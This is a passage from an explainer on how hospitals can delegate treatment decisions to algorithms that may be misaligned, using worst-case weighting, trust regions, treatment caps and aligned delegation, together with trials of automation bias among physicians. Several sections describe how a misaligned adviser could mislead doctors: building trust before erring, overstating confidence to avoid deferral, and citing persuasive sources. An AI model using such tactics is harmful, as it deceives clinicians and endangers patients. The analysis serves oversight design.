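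In the youngest group, the hospital allows inputs that can prove a patient will benefit but cannot lower anyone's chance of benefiting below about 32 per cent. The algorithm picks 18 of every 100 patients. If it is aligned, all 18 benefit, and if it is hostile, the hospital loses about 7 points.

By default, the hospital would treat everyone in the middle group and score 40 points per 100 patients. Instead, it treats 92 and lets the algorithm choose the 8 to leave untreated. The algorithm's inputs can prove that treatment would be useless for a patient, but they cannot raise any patient's chance that it will work above about 76 per cent. An aligned algorithm raises the score to 48, and a hostile one lowers it to 36.

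### Adding the groups together

The hospital can decide about each group separately, because its total payoff is the sum of the groups' payoffs. A group's size affects how much is at stake but not whether the hospital should delegate it.

Suppose there are 100 patients in each age group. If the hospital ignores the algorithm for every group, it scores 40 points in both the worst and the best case, all from the middle group. If it delegates the youngest group, it scores 33 in the worst case and 58 in the best. Delegating the middle group as well changes these scores to 29 and 67. If the hospital also gives the algorithm unrestricted data on the over-75s and 10 places to fill, the scores become 19 and 77.

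Connecting these points gives the frontier for this set of input restrictions, which has three straight segments and a kink wherever a new group joins. The gain per point of loss is about 2.8 on the first segment, 1.9 on the second and 1 on the third. Fudenberg and Liang prove in Theorem 1 that the frontier has this shape for any fixed restrictions, and that the groups join in order, starting with the one whose terms are most favourable.

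The restrictions a hospital chooses also depend on η. As η falls, the hospital delegates more groups and allows the algorithm more informative inputs for those already delegated. The table shows the resulting totals for the 300 patients.

| Weight on the worst case, η | Groups delegated | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | none | 40 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 18–39 | 39 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 18–39 and 40–75 | 29 | 67 |
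| 0.5 | all three | 12 | 87 |
| 0.25 | all three, with unrestricted inputs | −44 | 124 |

A hospital that would rather set a loss limit than a weight can find its limit in the table and use the corresponding weight. For example, if it will risk losing 11 points relative to ignoring the algorithm, it should choose the design for η = 0.6.

### How finely to divide the patients

A base rate near one half may only mean that the hospital has grouped different kinds of patients together. Suppose doctors know from past cases that half of the under-40s have a 7/9 chance of benefiting and the other half have a 1/9 chance. The average is still 4/9, but the hospital can treat only the first half and score 28 points per 100 patients, regardless of the algorithm's aims. Delegating the undivided group at η = 0.6 has a weighted value of only about 3 points.

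The hospital should therefore divide patients by everything it reliably knows before it compares base rates. The new groups have cutoffs of 0.64 and 0.56 instead of 0.90, because less uncertainty remains for the algorithm to resolve. A vendor has an incentive to use coarse groups, which make its product look more useful.

Statisticians call the choice of groups the reference class problem. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) discusses it for predictions, which can match the average outcome in broad groups while being wrong about narrower ones. But narrower groups contain fewer past patients, so their base rates are less certain.

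### Unequal stakes

The distance from one half matters only because the scoring so far counts a benefit and a needless treatment equally. If a benefit is worth β and a needless treatment costs α, a patient is worth treating when the chance of benefit is above

t = α / (α + β).

(Here β is the size of a benefit, not the weight on an adverse Nature.) Fudenberg and Liang show that the hospital should then rank groups by a scaled distance from t:

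(t − p) / (1 − p) if p is below both t and one half,

(p − t) / p if p is at least as high as both.

The divisor is how far the algorithm's data could move a patient's chance in the direction that would change the default decision. By the same argument as for equal stakes, each group's new cutoff is 1 minus its scaled distance.

If a needless treatment counts as −2, t is 2/3. The scaled distances are then 0.40 for the youngest group, 0.05 for the middle group and 0.63 for the oldest, with cutoffs of 0.60, 0.95 and 0.37. The middle group is now the first choice for delegation. Treating all of its patients scores only 10 points per 100, so a hostile algorithm that leaves the wrong patients untreated does little damage. At η = 0.6, the youngest group is exactly at its cutoff, so delegating it has no value.

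The ranking leaves out groups whose base rate lies between t and one half, and Fudenberg and Liang say these groups need a separate analysis. If a needless treatment did half as much harm as a beneficial treatment did good, t would be 1/3 and the youngest group would be one of them.

### Why systems in use hand over the easy cases

Medical AI often follows what looks like the reverse rule. In *learning to defer*, a model decides the cases it can handle and passes the rest to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, which aimed to make joint decisions more accurate and fairer. Under the standard rule, as Nalisnick and colleagues describe it, the model defers when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer is.

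The model tends to keep the common, predictable cases. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where only 3.2 per cent of the training images were in the rarer class. When the methods passed about 10 per cent of all cases to people, they passed on 38 to 48 per cent of the rarer class.

Companies and regulators have made similar choices. The German company Vara has European clearance for software that reports "clearly normal" screening mammograms without a radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. At least one radiologist reads each of the remaining scans. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, with doctors reviewing its output for the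 first 250 patients. The pilot excludes high-risk medicines and sends uncertain cases to clinicians, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

One reason for the difference is that each approach compares the algorithm with something different. Among the over-75s, a model that recommends treating nobody looks very reliable because it is right 90 per cent of the time, but the hospital could do the same without a model. Even a perfect model would add only 10 points per 100 patients. Among the under-40s, treating nobody is right only 56 per cent of the time, so a good model could add much more.

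Another reason is that Fudenberg and Liang give no value to doctors' time, and saving that time is the main attraction of automating easy cases. About 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal, and European programmes usually have two radiologists read each one. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations. Having radiologists read only the scans the AI rated high-risk could have cut human reading by about 70 per cent while missing 2.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening. A programme short of radiologists may find that trade-off attractive.

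The two approaches also address different failures. Learning to defer guards against honest mistakes and needs a trustworthy estimate of who is more likely to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this estimate must be accurate enough to identify where the model and the person each do better, which is impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe. A hostile algorithm could also keep cases from being deferred by reporting high confidence in them. If it cleared 70 per cent of mammograms, it could include every cancer among them. Theorem 2 avoids this problem because the hospital chooses the groups from its own records before the algorithm sees a patient.

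None of this proves that mammography programmes have chosen the wrong cases. If "treatment" means a radiologist's reading and about 3 per cent of scans are abnormal, reading every scan makes sense only if missing an abnormality is more than about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary reading. The threshold t is then below 3 per cent, so the base rate falls in the range that Fudenberg and Liang leave out.

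### Fairness between groups

Under Theorem 2, patients in different groups go through different decision processes. At η = 0.6, the algorithm decides which patients under 40 receive the treatment, while nobody over 75 receives it, although 10 in 100 patients in that age group would benefit. The younger groups also bear all the risk that the algorithm is hostile. The Hurwicz criterion does not account for this distribution because it adds up points across groups.

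In the United States, grouping patients by age also raises a legal question. A federal rule reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits the health providers it covers from using these tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. After a court struck down part of the wider regulation, the US health department said the regulation's core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026). The American College of Radiology has called the department's enforcement plans unclear.

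The rule doesn't appear to ban age as an input. The *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* says that providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as age and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but that the provision is not meant to hinder the tools' use. A hospital could argue that it sorts patients by how often treatment works, and that age matters only as evidence of this. The argument would be weak if the hospital used age in place of something it could measure directly, such as frailty or arrhythmia burden.

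Dividing patients by clinical findings instead would help with both the legal and the moral objection. If the 10 older patients who would benefit share a known feature, the hospital can put people with that feature in their own group and treat them without the algorithm. If they share no known feature, doctors can still consider older patients individually, though the model doesn't count any benefit from this.

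Using the same process for everyone wouldn't remove the unfairness. If the hospital delegated all three groups, the over-75s would have the worst ratio of possible gain to possible loss, at most 1.25 to 1. If it delegated none, the younger groups would give up a possible gain of 27 points to avoid a possible loss of 11. A hospital that cares who bears the risk could set a separate loss limit for each group, though this would lower the total somewhat.

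### When the recorded base rates are wrong

The base rates in a hospital's records can be biased, much as the risk score was biased by using low spending as a sign of low need. They can also go out of date. Vara warns that an AI system's performance can drift as European screening programmes extend their age ranges, and a group's base rate can change for the same reason.

At η = 0.6, the hospital should delegate any group whose base rate is between 1/6 and 5/6. Suppose the records show a base rate of 15 per cent for a group whose true rate is 25 per cent. The hospital then treats nobody in the group, when it should have let the algorithm choose about 5 patients in 100 to treat. This mistake lowers the Hurwicz score by only about 0.3 points per 100 patients, because delegation adds little to the score near a cutoff. But if the algorithm is aligned, 5 patients in 100 go without a treatment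 that would have helped them. If the records understate benefit mainly for a disadvantaged group, the patients who miss out will mostly belong to that group.

Errors inside the delegated range can do more damage. The design for the youngest group assumes that no finding can push a patient's chance below 32 per cent. If the true base rate is 30 per cent, that assumption must be false, because the average would be below the minimum. A hostile algorithm might then find 18 patients who cannot benefit, and the possible loss would rise from 7 points to 18.

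The groups that Theorem 2 ranks first present a further difficulty, because the best design changes abruptly when the base rate crosses one half. At η = 0.6, it treats about 23 per cent of a group whose base rate is just below one half, and about 77 per cent of a group whose base rate is just above it. The two designs score equally well at exactly one half, so mistaking a base rate just below one half for one just above it lowers the score only slightly, but more than triples the number of people who undergo the procedure. A hospital that knows only that the base rate is between 20 and 60 per cent can tell that the group is worth delegating at this η, but not whether the algorithm should choose whom to treat or whom to spare.

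## Deciding how far to follow advice when the clinician keeps the decision

In the designs so far, the algorithm chooses the patients. But often it only advises, and a doctor who has examined the patient decides. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) works out how such a doctor should use advice from a source that may be misaligned.

In their model the adviser has information about the patient that the doctor lacks, and it reports how likely each possible condition is. With a known probability α it is aligned and reports truthfully. (Here α is a probability, not the cost of a needless treatment.) Otherwise it can report anything. The doctor has some evidence of their own and judges each way of responding to reports by

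α × (expected payoff if the reports are true) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff that false reports can cause).

Dworczak and Smolin use the lowest payoff because nobody can rule out any particular output from a misaligned system, not because the doctor expects sabotage. They assume that the doctor knows how informative an honest adviser would be, for example how often it would report a 90 per cent chance of illness. The hospital in Fudenberg and Liang's paper doesn't know how informative its data are.

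### The trust region

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal way of responding amounts to choosing a set of reports to believe, which they call the trust region. When the only question is whether the patient is ill, the region is a range of probabilities around the starting estimate. The doctor accepts a report that falls inside the range and replaces one that falls outside with the nearest end of the range. The doctor then combines the result with their own evidence by Bayes' rule and takes the best action.

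A misaligned adviser can send any report it likes, so the harm it can do depends only on which responses the doctor is ever willing to make, not on which report leads to which response. The doctor limits that harm by ruling out the most extreme responses. The remaining responses should then be matched to reports in whatever way works best with an honest adviser. This means believing a report when the allowed range includes that belief, and otherwise adopting the closest belief within the range. With more than two possible conditions, the closest belief is the one whose recommended action would serve the patient best if the report were true.

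In their medical example, a doctor interviews a patient and decides whether to order further tests, while an AI system reads an X-ray. Half of the patients are ill, a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The doctor and the AI are equally well informed, and each is as likely to arrive at one probability of illness as at any other. For α above one half, the lower end of the trust region is

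[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α),

and the upper end is 1 minus that.

| Probability of alignment, α | Reports the doctor accepts as they stand |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | none |
| 0.6 | 45 to 55% |
| 0.75 | 36 to 64% |
| 0.9 | 24 to 76% |
| 0.99 | 8 to 92% |

Suppose that α is 0.75, the AI reports a 95 per cent chance of illness, and the interview alone suggests 30 per cent. If the report is taken at face value, combining it with the interview gives a chance of 89 per cent, and the doctor would order the tests. If the report is cut back to 64 per cent, the combined chance is about 43 per cent, and the doctor wouldn't order them. However high a chance the AI reports, the doctor orders tests only if the interview alone puts the chance of illness at 36 per cent or more.

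In the table, even a doctor who is 99 per cent sure the adviser is honest never lets it push the estimate beyond 92 per cent. An honest adviser rarely has grounds for a more extreme report, whereas a misaligned one would send such reports all the time if the doctor believed them, reporting near-certain illness for patients who look healthy and near-certain health for those who look ill. Moderate reports are safe to believe because a misaligned adviser gains nothing by sending them.

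The region also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing an illness is worse than ordering needless tests, the region moves upwards, so the doctor accepts higher reports than before, relies less on low ones, and gives an all-clear from the AI less weight than a warning.

Two assumptions are hard to meet in a clinic. The first is that the doctor's evidence is independent of the adviser's, given the patient's true condition, which would fail if both were reading the same X-ray. The second is that the probability α is known. A hospital that can only justify a range for α should use the lowest value in it, because true reports never do worse than the most damaging false ones. For a range of 0.75 to 0.95, it should use the 0.75 row.

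### How likely alignment has to be

When the only question is whether a patient is ill or healthy, the doctor should ignore any adviser whose chance of being aligned is one half or less. At exactly one half, a fully informed misaligned adviser can report the opposite of every patient's true condition. The doctor then learns nothing from a report, because it is as likely to be false as true.

A misaligned adviser has more difficulty making its reports worthless when there are more possible conditions. Suppose there are three possible diagnoses and an honest adviser would name the right one. The misaligned adviser has to make each diagnosis equally likely to be named, whatever the truth is. If α is one third, it can split its reports evenly between the two wrong diagnoses. If α is any higher, the right diagnosis is named more often than the others, so the doctor learns something from the report.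 Dworczak and Smolin prove that for N possible conditions the threshold lies between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows.

These low thresholds apply only when the decision can respond to small changes in belief. If a doctor has no private evidence and only two options, such as treating or not treating, the doctor never gains from an adviser with less than an even chance of being aligned. In that case, the doctor should also follow either all of the advice or none of it.

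### A worked example with and without a cap

For a choice between two actions, the threshold depends on two averages. Let G be the average gain from treating the patients whom an honest adviser would recommend, and L the average loss from treating the others, both counted per patient in the whole group. Dworczak and Smolin show that following the advice pays only if

α > max(L, G) / (L + G).

Take a group in which 40 per cent of patients would benefit, an adviser that knows exactly which ones, and the scoring of +1 for a benefit and −1 for a needless treatment. Then G is 0.4, L is 0.6, and the threshold is 0.6. Direct counting gives the same answer. In a group of 100, an honest adviser recommends the 40 who would benefit, for a payoff of 0.4. A misaligned one recommends the 60 who would not, for −0.6. Following the advice is therefore worth

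0.4α − 0.6(1 − α) = α − 0.6,

while ignoring it and treating nobody is worth 0.

Suppose the hospital fixes the treatment rate at 0.4, so the adviser has to recommend exactly 40 patients in 100. This doesn't reduce the value of an aligned adviser's recommendations. A misaligned adviser, however, can recommend only 40 of the 60 patients who would not benefit, rather than all 60. Following the advice is then worth 0.4α − 0.4(1 − α), and the threshold falls to 0.5. If the chance of alignment is 55 per cent, the advice is worth −0.05 without the fixed rate and 0.04 with it.

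Without a cap, the threshold in this kind of group is the larger of p and 1 − p, so if 10 per cent of patients would benefit, the doctor needs to be 90 per cent sure of the adviser. With a treatment rate of 10 per cent, being more than 50 per cent sure is enough.

The same arithmetic shows how the cap works together with the restricted inputs that Fudenberg and Liang recommend. Suppose the data show that 10 patients in 100 are certain to benefit and that the other 90 each have a one-third chance. The average chance of benefit is still 40 per cent.

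| Chance of alignment needed | Data that identify everyone who would benefit | Data that identify only 10 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on recommendations | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Fixed number of recommendations | 0.50 (40 in 100) | 0.25 (10 in 100) |

Restricting the adviser's data without capping its recommendations makes its advice less worth following. An honest adviser can then find only 10 good candidates, while a misaligned one can recommend all 90 of the others, for an expected loss of 30 points. Capping recommendations at 10 cuts the expected loss to about 3 points and leaves the possible gain at 10. A hospital that restricts the data but sets no cap may therefore be worse off than if it had used neither safeguard.

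### Reading the alignment probability as a Hurwicz weight

Dworczak and Smolin take their criterion from Hurwicz and interpret the weight on the good case as the probability of alignment. With perfect data, their criterion matches the one used earlier, with η = 1 − α. The capped threshold of 0.5 is therefore also where the Hurwicz hospital stopped relying on the algorithm.

The two criteria differ when the data are poor, because Dworczak and Smolin's doctor knows how good the data are and doubts only the adviser's honesty. If the data give half of the patients a 70 per cent chance of benefiting and the other half a 10 per cent chance, the uncapped threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.67. If the adviser has no useful information, following it is never worthwhile, however honest it is.

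The doctor might learn how good the data are from a vendor's validation study, but only if someone other than the vendor can vouch for the study.

### Advice from a source with known motives

A hospital may know what a vendor or sponsor wants even if it can't see how the product works. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2024) studies a sender who can secretly change how it assigns messages but must keep the total number of each message the same, because the receiver can count them. An adviser with a fixed number of recommendations is in this position.

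The paper's main example is a used-car dealer who rates cars as "pass" or "fail". Thirty per cent of the cars are good, and a buyer wants a car only if it has at least an even chance of being good. If the dealer could be held to a rating policy, its best choice would be to pass all the good cars and just enough bad ones to make up 60 per cent of the stock. But the dealer earns the same from any sale and would rather be left with good cars than bad ones. It can therefore fail all the good cars and pass bad ones instead, while still passing 60 per cent. Buyers foresee this, so the dealer cannot credibly give informative ratings. A school that grades its students also wants all of them hired, but it gains more from placing able students than weak ones, so it has no reason to swap their grades.

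Lin and Liu prove that a message policy is credible in this sense exactly when the sender can't gain by swapping messages among cases, in pairs or in longer cycles. If the sender's gain from a sale or a treatment falls as the case gets better for the receiver, the receiver gets no useful information. If the sender doesn't care which cases get which response, every policy is credible.

The drug company behind the Practice Fusion prompts may have been close to this last kind of sender, since it wanted more prescriptions and had no obvious reason to want them to go to the wrong patients. Fixing the number of recommendations would have removed much of its motive to mislead. An insurer that saves most by refusing the sickest patients is more like the car dealer. Even with a fixed number of approvals, it would still gain by approving healthier patients in place of sicker ones. A fully hostile algorithm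 also gains from every such swap, so a cap limits the damage but doesn't make its advice informative.

In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) asks how much information a decision-maker can count on getting from an agent that always wants a higher action, such as more intensive treatment, whatever the patient's condition. A fully automated rule guarantees no better result than the decision-maker could get without the agent. The rule can get truthful reports only if it leaves the agent equally well off whatever it reports, but then the agent has no reason to tell the truth.

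Leaving some decisions to a person can improve the guarantee. In Iakovlev's simplest example, the right action is either 0 or 1 and the agent knows which. Half the time, a fixed rule chooses 1 after a report of "high" and 0 after "low". Otherwise, a person reads the report and decides. If the agent uses both reports, it says "low" when the right action is 1 and "high" when it is 0. The person understands this and does the opposite of what the report suggests, so both reports earn the agent an average of one half. The reports are fully informative, although the fixed rule gets every case wrong. In the optimal design, the agent answers a yes-or-no question, the rule makes most decisions, and a person occasionally decides instead to keep the reports informative.

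This argument for human oversight doesn't depend on people being more accurate than algorithms, but it rests on some generous assumptions. The agent is assumed to have a single, known goal and no intent to do harm. Iakovlev also assumes that the agent doesn't send the same report every time, although none of these designs can prevent that. The person also has to work out what each report really means, which in the example is the opposite of what it appears to mean.

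### Whether doctors discount doubtful advice

Experiments suggest that doctors catch some bad advice, but much less than these models require. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

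Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. The group with unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with erroneous recommendations averaged 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1 per cent with erroneous advice. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

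These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the altered cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from bad advice misleading the physicians and how much from their missing the good advice that the other group received.

An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also lacked a comparison without AI, but it found a larger gap in readers' accuracy between good and bad advice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when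 it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. A misaligned system could likewise build trust by giving good advice until doctors relied on it.

Explanations may not stop biased advice from misleading clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the effect.

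Supporting evidence can make bad advice more dangerous. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. The study was not a randomised trial, and the AI's errors were not planted by the researchers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The AI's answers led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

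When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6 per cent of the time. Physicians did so in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The difference is large, though the numbers are small. Under the trust-region rule, a doctor caps the influence of advice that looks conclusive. These physicians gave up the right answer most often when the AI's advice looked best supported, and a misaligned system could choose its sources to exploit that.

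Errors like these are rare when the AI is good. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6 per cent of observations. This is reassuring about unintended mistakes by a system that is usually right, but it is little evidence of how the pathologists would have coped with a system that was trying to mislead them.

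### What a human veto is worth

Figures from Chanda and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much protection a doctor's judgement provides. Suppose doctors are right 70.8 per cent of the time on their own, adopt correct advice in 64.3 per cent of the cases where they were wrong, as in the study, and never change an answer that the AI agrees with. An adviser that is always right would then raise their accuracy to about 90 per cent, and one that is always wrong would lower it to about 46 per cent. Consulting the adviser improves average accuracy only if the chance that it is aligned is above 57 per cent.

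A doctor who copied every answer would need a chance of alignment above 71 per cent to break even, so independent judgement helps. But if every answer came with a source that seemed to support it, the break-even point would rise to about 67 per cent, and the veto would lose most of its benefit. Real doctors would probably notice an adviser that was always wrong, so these estimates are too pessimistic for crude sabotage. They may be about right, or too optimistic, for a system that errs only when it can make the error look convincing.

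A warning can recover part of the loss. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 AI-trained physicians who worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged across three language models from different families. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method works only if the three other models don't share the fault, because a green light on bad advice would make it more persuasive.

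A hospital can also apply the trust region before the doctor sees the report. Dworczak and Smolin suggest software that cuts extreme outputs back to the edge of the region, or sends them for a second reading or further tests. In the X-ray example, the screen would show 64 per cent instead of 95. The experiments give little reason to expect doctors to make this correction unaided, though in theory a doctor who understands the situation would.

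If doctors can overrule the algorithm, a cap on treatments keeps its protection only if they can't add patients of their own. Suppose that 40 per cent of patients would benefit and the algorithm may recommend treatment for at most 40 in 100. If doctors can only refuse recommended treatments, the loss can't exceed 40 points, however badly they are misled, and each needless treatment they refuse reduces it by a point. If they can also add patients, a misleading report could persuade them to treat more than 40, and the 40-point limit on the loss no longer holds. Where treatment usually works, the hospital needs a minimum number of treatments instead of a cap, so doctors should be free to treat patients the algorithm left out but not to withhold treatment from those it selected.

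## When the algorithm is partly misaligned rather than hostile

The outcome a hospital can guarantee depends on which aims it thinks the algorithm might have. Fudenberg and Liang allow for an algorithm with exactly the opposite aim to the hospital's. When the hospital can't rule that out, no safeguard can guarantee a better outcome than ignoring the algorithm. Many real conflicts of interest are narrower. An insurer, for example, wants to spend less but usually has no reason to want the wrong patients treated. If the hospital can rule out reversed aims, it can sometimes guarantee a much better outcome just by fixing how many patients the algorithm treats.

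### An insurer that dislikes spending

Suppose that 100 patients fall into four classes of need, which an insurer's algorithm can tell apart and the hospital cannot. The algorithm values a treatment at its benefit to the patient minus its cost to the insurer. The last three columns of the table show three ways the cost might vary with need.

| Need | Patients | Benefit per treatment | Constant cost | Slowly rising cost | Steeply rising cost |
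|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Moderate | 20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Low | 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| None | 50 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The hospital would like to treat the first three classes, for a total of 22 points. Without the algorithm, the best it can do is treat everyone, which scores 2.

If every treatment costs the insurer the same and the hospital sets no limits, the algorithm treats only the 10 high-need patients, because every other treatment costs the insurer more than it benefits the patient. This scores 8 points. If the hospital requires exactly 50 treatments, the insurer pays 30 points whichever patients the algorithm picks. The algorithm's best choice is then the 50 patients who benefit most, and the hospital gets its 22 points.

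Requiring a fixed number of treatments also works when the cost rises slowly with need. Without that requirement, the algorithm treats nobody, because every treatment costs more than it is worth to the insurer. But benefit rises faster than cost as need increases, so the algorithm ranks the patients correctly and again scores 22 when it has to treat 50.

With the steeply rising cost, each step up in need adds more cost than benefit, so the ranking reverses. The algorithm again treats nobody and does no harm when it is free to choose, but if it must treat 50 patients, it picks the 50 with no need, for a score of −20.

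A hospital that is sure the cost follows one of the first two patterns can therefore guarantee 22 points. If it can't rule out the third, the most it can guarantee is the 2 points it gets by treating everyone.

The best safeguard also depends on which aims the algorithm might have. Suppose the hospital thinks the cost is either constant or steeply rising, and gives probability x to steeply rising. Fixing the number at 50 is then worth 22 − 42x on average, and leaving the algorithm free is worth 8 − 8x. The hospital should fix the number if x is below about 41 per cent, leave the algorithm free if x is between 41 and 75 per cent, and ignore it if x is higher.

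A maximum number of patients treated doesn't help against a stingy insurer, because its algorithm would treat too few patients anyway. The hospital has to require a minimum or an exact number instead.

### The aims for which fixed numbers work

Frankel (2014) worked out the general version of this argument in *Aligned Delegation*. A principal hands many decisions to an agent, who observes a state θ for each one, such as a patient's need, and takes an action a. The principal has a belief about how the states are distributed but knows only a set of payoff functions that the agent might have. It wants the rule that gives the best result when the agent has the worst payoff function in that set.

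Frankel calls a rule *aligned delegation* if one strategy is best for every agent in the set and would also be best for an agent that shared the principal's aims. In the main case, each payoff function U has *increasing differences*, which means that for any higher action a₂ and lower action a₁, and any higher state θ₂ and lower state θ₁,

U(a₂ | θ₂) − U(a₁ | θ₂) ≥ U(a₂ | θ₁) − U(a₁ | θ₁).

For a yes-or-no treatment, this means the agent's gain from treating a patient never falls as the patient's need rises. The agent's objective may still favor treating far too many patients or far too few.

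The principal asks such an agent only to rank the patients, then matches the ranking to a list of actions fixed in advance. A list of 50 treatments and 50 refusals, for example, fixes the treatment rate at 50%. If the agent has given the treatment to the less needy of two patients, swapping them changes its payoff by the left side of the inequality minus the right side, which is never negative. No agent in the class can therefore gain by ranking dishonestly.

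Frankel proves that giving the agent some say over the number of treatments is no better for the principal than fixing the number, if the set includes sufficiently extreme agents. This holds, for example, if the set contains every payoff function with increasing differences. Whatever flexibility the principal allows, some agent in the set will use it to push the number as high or as low as possible, regardless of what the patients need.

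An agent with reversed aims has the payoff −U, which flips the inequality. The needier a patient is, the less the agent gains from treating them, so it profits from the swaps the principal wants to prevent. The insurer with steeply rising costs is also outside the class, although it is not hostile to patients. An agent that doesn't care who gets treated is inside the class, because the two sides of the inequality are equal for it. But the guarantee covers it only because Frankel assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Without that assumption, an indifferent algorithm could fill its places alphabetically, which would do no better than a lottery.

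The guarantee also requires the agent to have useful information. Frankel's principal knows the distribution of the states and that the agent sees them, which is more than Fudenberg and Liang's hospital knows.

### Patients who arrive one at a time

Ranking requires seeing all the patients first. Agents that agree on who is needier can still disagree about whom to treat when patients arrive at a clinic one at a time. Suppose there is one place for two patients, and each patient's need is zero, moderate or high with equal probability. If the first has moderate need, one agent would treat that patient and another would hold the place in case the second has high need.

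A quota still aligns the agents if they also agree on how to compare a patient they have seen with one they haven't. This holds when the gain from treatment rises in proportion to the state. It also holds for what Frankel calls altruism with private costs, where the agent's payoff is the principal's payoff plus a term that depends only on the action. The insurer with a constant cost per treatment is an example. A quota fixes the total of that term, so the agent can raise its own payoff only by raising the principal's.

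Deciding cases one at a time under a quota is less efficient than ranking them together. In one of Frankel's examples, the best action is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With two decisions, a ranking achieves 33 per cent of the possible gain from delegating, and a sequential quota achieves 18.75 per cent. With three decisions, they achieve 50 and 30.5 per cent. Both approach 100 per cent as the number of decisions grows, so the loss matters most for rare procedures and short quota periods.

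### Budgets for treatments that vary in amount

Some decisions concern an amount, such as hours of home nursing. Suppose the right number of hours for a patient is θ and the agent would rather give θ + λ, where the principal doesn't know λ. The agent's payoff is

−(a − θ − λ)² = −(a − θ)² + 2λa + terms that do not depend on a.

The first term is the principal's own payoff. If the principal fixes the total number of hours, the second term adds up to a constant, and the agent distributes the hours just as the principal would. With N decisions made together, this budget captures (N − 1)/N of the possible gain in Frankel's example, compared with (N − 1)/(N + 1) for a ranking.

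The budget does better because it gives the agent more freedom, but that freedom also makes it fail against more kinds of agent. An agent that prefers moderate amounts could give every patient the same number of hours and still meet the total. For agents that exaggerate or understate differences between cases, Frankel proposes fixing the variance of the amounts as well as their average.

### Bias about which patients to choose

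So far the agent has disagreed with the principal mainly about how much to treat. Fixing the number of treatments does not prevent favouritism, where the agent prefers some patients for reasons unrelated to need. Frankel's *Selecting Applicants* (2021) models this problem in hiring. The firm sees each applicant's test result, while the manager also has a private impression of each applicant and a bias for or against them.

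If the firm knows how well informed and how biased the manager is, it should set an acceptance rate for each test result. The rates should be chosen so that the weakest person accepted at each result has the same expected quality. Otherwise the firm could gain by accepting fewer people at one result and more at another. When quality, impressions and biases all follow normal distributions, the acceptance rate rises with the test result along an S-shaped curve. The curve should be steeper for a more biased or less informed manager, so that the test counts for more.

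A hospital's patient groups correspond to test results, and Fudenberg and Liang's treatment rates for each group have the same form. Frankel also describes a looser rule that a hospital could use, under which the manager may accept anyone, provided the average test score of those accepted reaches a minimum. If a hospital scored three groups at 20, 40 and 60 according to their base rates, the algorithm could replace two patients from the middle group with one from each of the others without changing the average.

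Under some conditions, this minimum is still the best rule when the firm doesn't know the manager's bias or skill. It constrains managers who are more biased or better informed, while the others already choose people whose average score is above it. But in the normal model, bias only makes the manager's ranking less accurate. An algorithm that preferred the worst candidates could meet the same minimum by choosing the worst people at each score.

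### When to allow a range, and when to allow everything

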